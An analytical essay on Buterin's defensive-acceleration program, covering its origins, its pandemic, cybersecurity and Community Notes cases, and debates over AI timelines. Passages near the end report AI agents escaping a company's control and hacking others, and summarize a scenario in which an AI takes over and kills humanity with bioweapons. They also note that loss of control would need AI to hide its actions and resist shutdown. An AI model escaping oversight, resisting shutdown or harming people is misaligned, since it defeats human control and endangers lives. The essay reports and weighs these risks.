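# Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration as a middle path in AI

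## What Buterin proposed in 2023 and whom he was answering

Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay of about 10,000 words. It is a program for choosing which technologies to develop first. He argued for speeding up those that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, without putting AI in the hands of one government or company.

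Vitalik Buterin is a Russian-born programmer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly so no single owner can rewrite it). He also writes essays on technology and government and helps fund research on airborne disease.

### The quarrel of late 2023

Buterin published his proposal on 27 November 2023, after months of argument in the technology industry over how fast to develop AI. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More such calls followed, and by October, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, even Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that something should be done.

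Marc Andreessen, a billionaire venture capitalist who had made his name with an early web browser, posted a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described it as attacking regulation in "bolder, brasher strokes" than Silicon Valley had heard for years. Andreessen argued that AI will prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so delaying it lets those deaths happen and is "a form of murder". He based this on a broader view of progress, quoted in Fortune (2023), in which markets and innovation form a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward without end. A critic at 404 Media replied that Andreessen was fighting a strawman, since most reasonable people like technology in the abstract.

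Andreessen had allies in effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants people to develop technology, including AI, as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good. Many of them had come to see advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

On 17 November, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Employees threatened to quit en masse, and within days he was back. The board gave almost no account of its reasons, which was one of Buterin's complaints. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, read the episode as a battle between effective altruists trying to slow AI and e/acc supporters backing Altman and growth, but there is too little evidence to support so simple an explanation. Buterin thought OpenAI's structure was well meant, since a nonprofit board was supposed to restrain a company that needed investors' money. In practice, he wrote,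 it was an "abject failure" that left five unaccountable people to decide on secret information and drove the staff to side with a billionaire. He saw the same fault in many other plans to save the world, which give a small group great power with little transparency and hope that the group uses it well.

### A fork in the road

Buterin opened the essay with three cartoons based on an internet meme of a boy on a road to a castle. In the anti-technology cartoon, safety lies behind the boy, and the only way forward leads to a dark castle under thunderclouds. In the accelerationist cartoon, a bear is chasing him and the single road leads to a bright castle, so his only possible mistake is going too slowly. Buterin's own cartoon keeps the bear but adds a fork in the road, so the boy has to run and could go the wrong way.

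Buterin makes several arguments that Marc Andreessen could have endorsed. He thinks the past was bad and that delaying technology by even a decade does great harm. His chart of life expectancy over the last century or so shows dips during the world wars, the Spanish flu and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, but the overall rise is much larger. In a March 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he added that Germany was a better place to live in 1955 than in 1930. He is also wary of what past campaigns for restraint led to, noting that the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s helped to inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

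They disagree about what causes the improvement. Buterin argues that version N of a civilization's technology causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it, but only when people set out to fix it. Rich countries have largely ended the kind of air pollution behind London's Great Smog of 1952, and Buterin saw a similar change in China, where he encountered smog in 2014 but often found clear air by 2020. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to save the ozone layer, which has been recovering for decades. Solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and public funders to work on them. He thinks that if the world is left to pursue profit, it puts too much effort into some directions and too little into others.

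The physicist Michael Nielsen agreed with much of this, but pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin never specifies which changes to markets would correct the balance. Nielsen also observed that progress sometimes means giving up a technology, as people did with asbestos and with CFCs, the refrigerant gases that were destroying ozone. Buterin's best example, the protection of the ozone layer, is at least as much a success for restriction as for acceleration, because the Montreal Protocol worked by phasing out CFCs as new refrigerants took their place.

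People can repair a technology's damage only if some of them survive it, which is why Buterin treats AI as an exception. People who dismiss worries about AI compare it to the printing press, contraception, the airplane and social media. All of those met fierce opposition, and Buterin agrees that the pessimists were wrong about them on balance. But he thinks AI may belong to a much smaller class, in which a more capable kind of being overtakes an older one, as multicellular life surpassed single cells and humans surpassed monkeys. He put the question to Wiblin as "is AI the next big tool or is AI the alternative to man?" He granted that AI so far "has absolutely been a tool", but he bases his case on the trend of machines gaining one ability after another that people had considered distinctively human.

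If AI is a new kind of mind, the chart of life expectancy is poor evidence about it, since every technology behind that curve was a tool. A nuclear war or the worst climate change would leave survivors somewhere to rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task) might leave none. Buterin also fears that humans would live on as the pets of such machines and that a dictator could use AI to make his rule permanent. He can therefore believe, without contradiction, that delaying technology is usually a mistake and that AI calls for unusual care. His case for treating AI differently depends largely on its being a new kind of mind, which he treats as a serious possibility but not as something he has shown.

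### Mountains, water and steppe

The offense-defense balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the available technology. Buterin uses "attack" broadly: it covers invasions, hacks, scams and anything else people do against the interests of others who then feel they have to respond.

Buterin's core argument begins with geography. Switzerland gives its cantons a great deal of power, settles major questions by referendum, and has a president whom many residents cannot name. It kept these arrangements while Nazi Germany and its allies surrounded it for about four years, partly through skilled politics and partly because mountains make invasion difficult. The sea protects islands in a similar way. Buterin draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers with continental ones. A country protected by water can safely trade, welcome foreigners and govern itself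 freely. The Mongolian steppe has no such barriers, so a people conquers its neighbors or submits to them, which leads to harsh government. If easy defense does favor free government, and technology can make defense easy as terrain does, then people can deliberately support free government by building defensive technologies.

He also argues, without relying on geography, that groups without a central authority are bad at punishing. He learned this as an adviser to Gitcoin, a program in which Ethereum users steer grants toward projects they value. After some of the money went to Twitter influencers whom some people did not admire, he proposed letting users also pay a dollar to take money away from a project, and lots of people hated the idea. So penalties tend to be left to a central board. Good protection reduces the need for penalties. If the internet is secure, governments have less reason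 to invade people's privacy to pursue each hacker, and if vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to go after superspreaders.

The geographical argument is more memorable than the other but weaker. Japan in the 1930s was an island power, militarist at home and brutal abroad. Earlier, under the Tokugawa shoguns, the sea had helped protect more than two centuries of hereditary military rule that kept most foreigners out. Britain, which Buterin himself offers as a maritime power, was fairly free at home while it conquered India. Mountainous Afghanistan is another exception. Buterin claims only a tendency, so a few exceptions do not refute him, but his own evidence is also just a few cases, chosen because they fit.

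The sea protected Japan but not Korea or Manchuria, which Japanese ships could reach. A barrier that shields only one side makes aggression safer for that side. The argument therefore holds only if defenses protect victims as well as aggressors, and also protect people from their own rulers, which the sea never did for the Japanese. One can read the other meanings of Buterin's "d", decentralized and democratic, as an answer to this problem. Effective altruists had already argued for "differential technology development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and Buterin acknowledges their influence. He adds that people should not have to depend on one central protector.

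### Four areas of defense

Buterin first sorts defensive technology by whether it deals with atoms or bits. He then divides the atoms category by scale and the bits category by whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is.

| Area | What it guards against | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Satellite internet, home solar power, local food production |
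| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filtering, early detection, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, where the attacker is plain to all | Encryption, proofs that reveal nothing beyond the fact they prove |
| Information | Scams and falsehoods, where people dispute who is attacking | Community Notes (user-written corrections on X), prediction markets |

In large-scale physical defense, Buterin cares less about missile shields than about resilience. His model is Starlink, the satellite service that kept Ukraine online with little equipment on the ground. He wants something similar for electricity, with solar power for every home or village, and for food and possibly vaccines. His reason is an estimate that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, and fewer from blast and radiation. A village that produces its own food and power would avoid much of the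 harm from broken supply chains, and local food production is hard to turn into a weapon.

Buterin is wary of weapons themselves. Ukraine, with almost no navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which is a strong example for people who believe in defense. But he told Wiblin that an engineer who takes up military work to help Ukraine may find a year later that the war in the news is the one in Gaza. Enthusiasm for military technology in general requires trust that the leading power will stay both ahead and good, and Buterin does not have that trust.

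Buterin's caution about military defense weakens his theory somewhat. The Swiss mountains stopped armies, but he mostly leaves that kind of defense aside, and air filters and encryption would not stop an invasion. The argument for most of the technologies in his table is the more modest one that protected people have less need to coerce one another, which the Alps illustrate.

### Why both camps liked it

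Wiblin thought the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account devoted to the danger that AI will kill everyone, had ever retweeted approvingly. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, credited Buterin's temperament and contrasted it with the contempt for opponents he saw in Andreessen. Nielsen liked that Buterin had no "totalizing vision" and was trying to manage several competing aims, while e/acc and its opponents each pushed one.

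Buterin's own explanation was that readers on each side found their worst fear taken seriously, whether they feared that AI would kill everyone or that the authority created to prevent this would become an inescapable tyranny. Safety advocates were telling engineers to stop, and e/acc supporters were telling them they were already heroes. Buterin told them to keep building, at a profit if they could, but to be more selective about what they built. The startup incubator Entrepreneur First responded by opening a program for defensive companies, with a stipend for founders and an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

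Wiblin questioned this wide approval. He said a cynic would notice that Buterin tells enthusiasts they are right about technology and tells the worried they may be right about AI, but never decides which of these should drive policy. Buterin answered that policy has more than one dimension, and that it includes what individuals and companies choose to build as well as what governments do. He thought he could achieve more by working across these dimensions than by pushing only for faster or slower development. For example, a programmer who wants to accelerate something could stop building bigger models and work on tools that a person steers, such as drawing software in which an artist and an AI revise a picture together over twenty rounds.

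This is a good answer, but Wiblin had asked a slightly different question, about how fast AI should be developed. People can want filtered air in every school whatever they think about pausing AI, and Buterin is right that the dispute over pace had crowded out such measures. On pace itself, he said in 2024 only that some sectors might turn out to need slowing, and that we should neither assume this nor rule it out. He has since been more willing to take sides. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) opposes the plan of having safety-minded companies race to build dangerous AI first.

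Wiblin raised another worry on behalf of the accelerationists, who feel that society already blocks nearly everything. If some technologies are given priority, officials could always justify shutting down other work by saying that people should be working on something better. Buterin called this fair and added the opposite risk, that e/acc companies would claim to be building the defensive version of AI. He had seen this happen in Ethereum. When he writes that something would be good to do, people redescribe what they were already doing as service to his vision and change perhaps a tenth of their behavior. He conceded that slogans need enforcement, by people who care more about the goal than about making their existing business look compatible with it. But he added that this is true of any ideology, so perhaps the complaint is about trying to improve the world at all.

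People can borrow any ideology's label, but "defensive" is an especially easy one to borrow. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the software's owner and attackers, and its seller can honestly call it protection. Balvi, the fund against airborne disease that grew out of Buterin's cryptocurrency donations, requires the projects it funds to be open source. Outsiders can at least check whether a project is open source, though a published design may still help attackers more than defenders.

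## Three cases of defense: a pandemic, software flaws and false claims online

Buterin's most detailed example is biological. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he asked Wiblin to imagine someone releasing an airborne virus with a long incubation period, a 45% death rate and an R0 of 18. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Epidemiologists usually put measles, one of the most contagious diseases, at 12 to 18. Buterin said that today such a virus would reach every major city before anyone began planning a response.

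### A plague with the worst numbers

The first layer of his defense is early detection. Laboratories would test sewage for unusual pathogens, and analysts would search social media for clusters of people reporting illness. He wants anyone to be able to run these tools, so that no government could hide an outbreak. He thinks good use of public data might have revealed COVID about a month sooner.

A month matters greatly at this rate of spread. If ten days pass between one person's infection and the infections that person causes, a month covers three generations, and each case leads to 18 × 18 × 18, or 5,832, new ones. But the long incubation period makes social media less useful, because people post about symptoms only once they have them. Sewage can reveal an infection earlier if people shed the virus before they feel ill. Buterin conceded that detectors tuned to COVID would catch a modified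 COVID far more easily than an unfamiliar pathogen.

The second layer is clean air. A HEPA filter traps nearly all the particles in the air that passes through it, and ultraviolet light disables airborne viruses. Buterin imagined cutting the average time an infectious particle stays in a room from an hour to a minute, and thought this could bring R0 down from 18 to 9 or less without anyone changing their behavior.

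Starting from one case, an R0 of 18 produces about 1.9 million new infections in the fifth generation, and an R0 of 9 produces about 59,000. At 45% mortality, that generation would have about 850,000 deaths at the higher R0 and 27,000 at the lower. But at an R0 of 9 the outbreak still grows ninefold each generation, and it passes a million new cases per generation only about one and a half generations, or roughly fifteen days, later than at an R0 of 18.

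His estimate that R0 would halve is also modest for so large an improvement in the air. In a well-mixed room, the amount of virus in the air is proportional to how long it stays there, so reducing that time from an hour to a minute cuts the amount by a factor of sixty. But people would still infect each other at close range and in places without equipment. If risk is proportional to the amount of virus inhaled, and the cleaned rooms account for half of all transmission, R0 falls to 9.15.

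A hospital isolation room typically changes its air about twelve times an hour, so a particle stays there for five minutes on average. Using that weaker standard in the same rooms gives an R0 of 9.75, which is hardly worse. Extending it to places that account for 90% of transmission gives 3.15. So on these assumptions, putting ordinary filters in many more buildings is much better than putting excellent ones in a few. The real benefit would be smaller if a tiny dose can infect someone. Engineers can measure how fast a device clears a room, but showing how many infections it prevents is much harder, because people who work or study in a filtered building also catch diseases elsewhere.

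The third layer is a vaccine, and filters help here more than their effect on growth suggests. An outbreak shrinks only when each case infects fewer than one other person. Suppose a vaccine prevents 95% of the infections vaccinated people would otherwise catch. With an R0 of 18, more than 99% of people would need it. If filters halved R0 to 9, about 94% would need it. If masks and caution halved R0 again, 82% would, a level of coverage some countries have achieved with other vaccines.

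Buterin wants it to take only a few days to go from sequencing a virus to manufacturing a matching vaccine. He favors nasal vaccines. The first COVID vaccines reduced symptoms but did much less to stop transmission, and he thinks a vaccine that works where the virus enters the body could do better. People could also give it to themselves, and he imagines a machine in every village that prints the doses.

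Vaccine design is already fast, though. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of seeing the virus's sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorized it that December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time in between. Regulators might accept far less testing for a disease this deadly, but nearly everyone would have to trust the new vaccine enough to take it. Buterin hopes that good infrastructure would make compulsion unnecessary, but the 94% figure implies that this would require a great deal of voluntary cooperation. An attacker might also want to use a village machine that can print biological material to order.

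### The perfect bug finder

In software, Buterin expects defenders to win in the end because they see the code first. He asked Wiblin to imagine a free AI tool that finds every flaw in a program. Attackers would have it too, but developers would add it to the automatic checks they run on each change, and the AI might also fix the flaws. By the time code reached the public internet, attackers would have no flaws left to find. He said in 2024 that this felt very far away, but that AI can go from no ability to superhuman ability within half a decade.

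The tool has to be almost perfect for this to work. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the developer's tool finds 95. An attacker with the same tool will miss the same five, but an attacker with an equally good tool that makes different mistakes will probably find four or five of them, and needs only one. An attacker with a stronger model than the developer's is even more likely to find one.

The argument also barely covers code already in use. Hospitals, factories and water companies run programs that are decades old, some from suppliers that have gone out of business. Attackers can search these programs for flaws today. Even when a supplier writes a fix, customers have to install it. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disable computers around the world whose owners had not installed the fix, including many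 in British hospitals. A better bug finder might have led to an earlier fix, but it would not have removed the delay in installing it. Publishing a fix can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Buterin also hopes AI will help with formal verification, in which programmers prove mathematically that code meets a written specification. People write these proofs slowly, but an AI can write them while a small, separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. The proof guarantees only what the specification covers. For example, a cryptocurrency wallet proven never to send money without its owner's signature would still send money to a swindler who persuaded the owner to sign.

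Buterin wants software that works for the user. MetaMask, a popular crypto wallet, blocks known scam sites. Rabby, another wallet he uses, warns people before they pay an unfamiliar address and simulates a transaction to show what it would do. He would like AI to offer similar protection across the internet. He sees difficulty in finding companies that profit from users' long-term satisfaction, since the applications people visit often profit from exploiting them.

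### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Proving that a program carries out a cipher correctly does not prove that the cipher is hard to break. Cryptographers mostly trust a cipher because skilled people have tried to break it and failed, and people now also use AI to try.

Buterin warned in a post on 8 October 2026 that AI could weaken Ethereum's security. According to Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, he was particularly concerned about lattice-based cryptography, which depends on the difficulty of solving problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers had been turning to it to protect against future quantum computers. He advised developers to rely on it less, but told cryptocurrency holders not to rush to move their money to new wallets.

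Two months later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies reported them to the US government, withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

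This was partly a success for defense, because the people who found the weaknesses warned others instead of using them. But users cannot fix a broken mathematical assumption with one update. They have to replace the algorithm wherever it appears, and this does not protect encrypted messages that an eavesdropper has already copied. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but brought their deadline forward to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call for everyone to move faster. Small hospitals lack the large security teams that these companies have.

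The secrecy was a particular problem for Ethereum. *Buterin* (Halvorsen, 2026) reported that US agencies had not named the affected algorithms. On 6 December, Buterin downgraded the algorithm that Ethereum's validators (the computers that approve its transactions) use to sign blocks, from comfortably safe to "maybe within nation-state reach". He based this on what he called unverified whisper networks. The Ethereum Foundation told people to treat another algorithm, BN254, as insecure. Many of the zero-knowledge proofs that Buterin had promoted as a defensive technology depend on it. The Foundation also advised users of Tornado Cash, a private payment service, to withdraw their money over the coming weeks. Three days earlier, nine Bitcoin developers had said they knew of no concrete attack and had no inside information.

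Publishing the details would have helped attackers, so there was a good reason for secrecy. But the secrecy left two companies and a government with knowledge that a decentralized network needed, and the network's developers had to plan around rumors. Buterin's program is supposed to keep people from depending on a few institutions in this way.

The defenders also disagree about which cryptography to adopt. NIST's main post-quantum standards use lattices, the type of cryptography Buterin warned about in October. Ethereum is now redesigning its plans around hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse and don't use lattices or the curves under suspicion. Anthropic has published research on lattices, but the joint statement describes the new weaknesses as unrelated to that research.

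Buterin thinks AI may weaken some cryptographic systems but not break them all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reported his view that a cleverer attack can be so complicated to run that it saves nothing in practice. Developers could counter many other attacks with longer keys, though these would slow systems down. He expects one large disruption, after which cryptography settles at a tougher standard. As in his argument about software bugs, defenders are exposed during the change but do well once it is complete.

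### Notes that both sides accept

Volunteers write the corrections in Community Notes and other volunteers rate them, but X does not choose which notes to publish by vote count alone. Buterin likes the system because its algorithm is public and no official decides what is true.

*Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm, describes how it turns ratings into numbers: 0 for "not helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 1 for "helpful". Most people rate only a few notes, so the table of users and notes is mostly empty. The software looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings it does have, using a method called matrix factorization:

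predicted rating = baseline + user friendliness + note helpfulness + (user polarity × note polarity)

A friendly user rates most notes highly. Polarity usually corresponds to political leaning, although the software infers it from who agrees with whom, without anyone labeling users as left or right. The last term raises the predicted rating when a user and a note have polarity of the same sign and lowers it when the signs differ. The note's helpfulness is what remains after allowing for this.

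In a small example, 90 voters have a polarity of +1, 10 have a polarity of −1, and the baseline and everyone's friendliness are zero. If only the larger camp likes a note, the note's helpfulness plus its polarity must equal 1, and its helpfulness minus its polarity must equal 0, so its helpfulness and polarity are both 0.5.

| Note | Larger camp's average | Smaller camp's average | Average of all votes | Helpfulness |
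|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the larger camp likes it | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Everyone likes it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four in five of each camp like it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A plain average would rank the partisan note above the third one, but the helpfulness score ranks it below, however large the bigger camp is. This result depends on setting zero polarity halfway between the camps. If the average voter counted as neutral instead, the partisan note would score 0.9 on helpfulness, and the formula would fit the votes equally well. X's software selects between such solutions by penalizing large values, most heavily for helpfulness, so real scores reflect those penalties as well as the votes.

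Buterin examined the results and found that the notes with extreme polarity were as partisan as he expected. One of the most helpful notes pointed out that a picture of a drone show over Mexico City was AI-generated. Another corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly figure for COVID deaths as a daily one. That correction suited one side politically, but people on both sides could see it was right. The method works less well for a true statement that one camp refuses to accept, and it doesn't protect against a mistake that both camps share.

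Agreement also takes time. During the war in Gaza, users complained that notes appeared a day after false reports had spread. If a post gets half its remaining views every six hours, even a perfectly persuasive note that appears after a day is too late for about 94% of the people who will ever see the post. Buterin said X had made notes faster, but he doubted that people can reliably form correct opinions very quickly. In *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), submitted to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the nonprofit ISD-US found that many notes receive few or no ratings and that contributors rarely see any effect from their work. It regarded some of this friction as inherent in a design that puts consensus before speed, and suggested rewarding regular contributors with statistics and status.

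To reduce delay, Buterin proposes borrowing from prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen. Voters whose early ratings matched the consensus two days later would get more weight in future votes. That could speed up the process, but it would also reward people for guessing what others will think.

He also reported a complaint that Russia's supporters were using large numbers of accounts to get notes about Ukraine taken down. The method may be vulnerable to this because it gives a minority real influence, which makes impersonating that minority worthwhile. In the small example, if ten fake accounts that have voted like the smaller camp in the past reject the note everyone likes, the average of all votes falls only from 1 to 0.91, but the smaller camp's average falls to 0.5 and the note's helpfulness to 0.75.

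Buterin wants researchers to design voting systems with a proven limit on the damage a given number of captured accounts can do. He did this earlier for a method of distributing grants, by capping the money any pair of users can direct to a project. An attacker with ten accounts controls 45 pairs, and one with a hundred controls 4,950, so the maximum theft is known for any number of accounts and grows roughly with the square of that number. He suggested that similar mathematics could protect Community Notes.

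### Who pays

Buterin told Wiblin that one of the two main criticisms of his essay was that nobody would fund the work, because companies want profits and governments want votes soon. He agreed that this was a real problem and gave the example of clean air and better vaccines, which were neglected once public attention moved from COVID to the invasion of Ukraine. He thought many basic protections would need "maybe at most $5 billion of government money".

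He gave no breakdown of that figure, which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic. At $100 each, it would buy 50 million portable air filters, before the cost of electricity and replacement parts. That is enough for many classrooms and clinics, but far too few for every indoor room, which is what he says he wants.

The objection is strongest for disease, because a restaurant that cleans its air pays the whole bill while much of the benefit goes to people its customers meet later. A software company has more reason to pay for removing bugs, since doing so protects its own business. Community Notes depends largely on volunteers.

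Buterin's own contribution began by accident in 2021, when the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu gave him a large share of its supply. He gave much of it to CryptoRelief, a group responding to COVID in India, and expected the donation to raise at most $25 million before the price collapsed. The donation raised about $470 million. CryptoRelief spent over half on the emergency and on India's medical infrastructure, and another part went to Balvi.

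Balvi has paid for research on long COVID, better masks, home tests, air cleaning and open-source vaccines. It also supported EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of epidemics. Buterin, who funds these projects, says they sped the field up considerably and improved knowledge of long COVID, but he does not show that any of them has stopped an outbreak.

Entrepreneur First tried to attract private money instead. Its defensive program gave founders 12 weeks to find partners and ideas, then 12 more to prepare to raise money. Matt Clifford, who co-founded the incubator, called defensive technology one of the most important ideas in the world. But such a program can fund only defenses that somebody will buy, and although founders can start a company in six months, they can rarely protect many people in that time.

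Wiblin found it extraordinary that governments had done so little when the costs were so small. Buterin joked that it might be up to "a bunch of crypto dog people to actually finish the job". The dog coins raised nearly nineteen times what he had expected, but that was still less than a tenth of his $5 billion.

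## Whether defense can keep pace with offense

Even a well-funded defense program would fail if AI helped attackers more than defenders. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and computer scientist, raised this worry in response to Buterin's essay, and Wiblin put a version of it to Buterin in the 80,000 Hours interview. An AI that was a much better scientist than any human would speed up research in every direction at once. An advantage for attackers in even one direction could be enough to destabilize the world or kill everyone, so defenders would have to be lucky in all of them.

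In his reply to the essay, Dai gave manipulation as an example. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trying things and keeping whatever works, but teaching one to protect them seems much harder, since someone would first have to say how manipulation differs from honest persuasion. He also worried that science would advance faster than wisdom, since developers can train an AI on questions with checkable answers, and philosophy has few of those. Finally, he expected AI to favor large organizations, because copies of one AI could run much of an economy without the usual difficulty of getting people to cooperate. That could undermine the decentralized part of Buterin's program even if defense kept pace with offense.

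### Cannons and castles

Buterin replied that strong defenses can make up for weak ones. Cannons made castles useless, but he isn't sure that war as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. He said technology may eventually reach a state that is reasonably safe for defenders, but sudden jumps along the way upset arrangements that depended on the old limits, and people become opportunistic. He admitted that nobody knows how much room for error there is.

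The history of cannons is less reassuring than Buterin makes it sound. Ottoman guns helped break the walls of Constantinople in 1453. Within several decades Italian engineers were building low, thick fortifications that could withstand cannon fire, but by then the Byzantine Empire was gone. Europe could adapt because the siege had destroyed only one of its many states, but nobody would be left to adapt after a weapon that killed everyone. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that very rapid AI progress would, by default, leave no time for slow trial and error, which is how people have usually caught up with new weapons. Buterin's historical examples therefore don't show that defense could keep pace with a threat that allows no second attempt.

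His better reply was that fixing cybersecurity would "kneecap" every doom scenario in which the AI has to hack something. How much this helps depends on how attacks are structured. Suppose AI opens 20 separate routes to catastrophe and defenders have an independent 95% chance of closing each one. They would close all 20 only 36% of the time, which illustrates Dai's worry. But if an attack requires three steps, such as hacking a laboratory, making a pathogen there and spreading it unnoticed, and defenders have an independent 50% chance of stopping each step, the attack succeeds one time in eight. The most valuable defenses are therefore those that block a step many attacks share, although a clever enough attacker would look for a way around them.

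### Machines, bodies and air

Wiblin suggested that the balance might depend on whether the target is a machine or a person. When one machine attacks another, programmers can change almost anything in the target to fix a weakness they discover, so Wiblin thought computer security might be neutral or even favor defense. People, whom he called a "legacy piece of technology", can't be redesigned this way. A vaccine only prompts the existing immune system, which may not be able to fight off the infection, as HIV to some extent shows.

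In response, Buterin proposed putting machines between people and whatever might attack them, as crypto wallets that block scams already do. Wiblin accepted that this could work against attacks that use information, but thought it would do little against a designed pathogen. He then partly withdrew the objection because they had just been discussing air purification. Clean air protects people without altering their bodies, and a filter works whether or not anyone has identified the virus.

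That is a good answer for airborne disease, but germs can also travel in food, water or insects. Buterin said offense and defense both advance in sudden steps. For example, an attacker with advanced nanotechnology might get past biological defenses altogether. For defense, he mentioned uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, so that a person could keep a running backup. Wiblin called this "a bit out there". It also somewhat supports his point that human bodies are hard to defend, since uploading protects people by moving them out of their bodies.

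### Five years or fifty

Besides funding, the main criticism Buterin had heard was about time. People could need decades to put filters in most buildings, replace old software and set up local vaccine production. If superintelligence arrives in five years, much of that work will come too late. Buterin called the criticism fair. He thought superintelligence could arrive in five, fifty or five hundred years, and that people should do work suited to each case. He added that even someone who expects it in five years and wants to delay AI needs to know what the extra time is for.

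Spreading the work is sensible for someone who doesn't know the date, but there is a reason to put more of it into preparing for an early one. People will have other chances to install air filters if the date is fifty years away, and may not if it is five. So uncertainty about the date favors equipment that already exists over inventions such as a vaccine printer in every village.

People who worry about AI often compare their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or something comparably terrible. Buterin put his at about 10% in November 2023 and lowered it to 8% or 9% by March 2024, mainly because progress seemed to have slowed. The leap from 2022 to 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began telling people they were its enemies, had felt bigger to him than anything in the following year. One of his explanations was that companies had made a one-time discovery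 that they could spend a billion dollars on training instead of a hundred. This surprised Wiblin because GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million, far less than a large technology company could afford. Buterin also saw some signs that companies were being more careful.

Wiblin's own estimate of the risk was around 10%, which he called almost the most inconvenient probability. He reasoned that the benefits of faster AI would clearly outweigh a one-in-a-thousand risk, while going ahead would be crazy if the risk were one in two. Buterin compared this intermediate risk to COVID, which was dangerous enough to matter but mild enough for people to argue about.

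In a January 2025 essay that Bitcoinist quoted, Buterin warned that superintelligence might be as little as five years away and that "we can't just accelerate the good". That July he still expected it later than 2027. He noted that the length of task an AI could do by itself was doubling about every seven months, which would bring it to a whole human career by the mid-2030s. Starting from two-hour tasks, reaching the 80,000 hours of a working life takes a little over fifteen doublings. AI would get there in 2034 if each doubling took seven months, or in 2030 if each took four, so a modest error in the trend moves the date by years.

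In November 2026 Buterin said that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and were now proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. He described one school that expects a revolution on the scale of industrialization and another that thinks AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. He claimed only "medium confidence" in his own views and thought anyone with more was "totally crazy". Online lists of p(doom) estimates now give 12% for him. The number deserves little weight by itself. Buterin never showed a calculation behind it, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) includes the comment that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

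Events in computer security give a better idea of the pace. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by March 2026 Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. In April it announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a security crisis. AI agents began escaping OpenAI's control in May and hacking other companies in July. Defenders got an early warning, as Buterin would want, but they had months to act on it, and some of his defenses need decades. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. So there may still be time, but the five-year case deserves more weight now than Buterin gave it in 2024.

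### The reply to "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies build superhuman AI by 2027. In its worse ending, an AI named Consensus-1 gains control of the world and covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it quietly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

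In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objected that only the attacker gets stronger in the scenario. Cancer and aging are curable by 2029, yet ordinary people face the attack with roughly the defenses they have today. He argued that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

His figures for disease were bolder than the ones he had given Wiblin. He said better air would cut transmission by a factor of four, telling people at once that they are infected by three, and strengthening the immune system in the nose and lungs by one and a half. Multiplied together, these make 18, within the range of 10 to 20 that he said would stop even measles from spreading. A factor of 18 would just about do so, since it would lower measles' R0 from 12 to 18 down to between 0.67 and 1. At a factor of 10, measles would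 still spread, with each case infecting between 1.2 and 1.8 others. Multiplying the three factors also assumes that their effects don't overlap.

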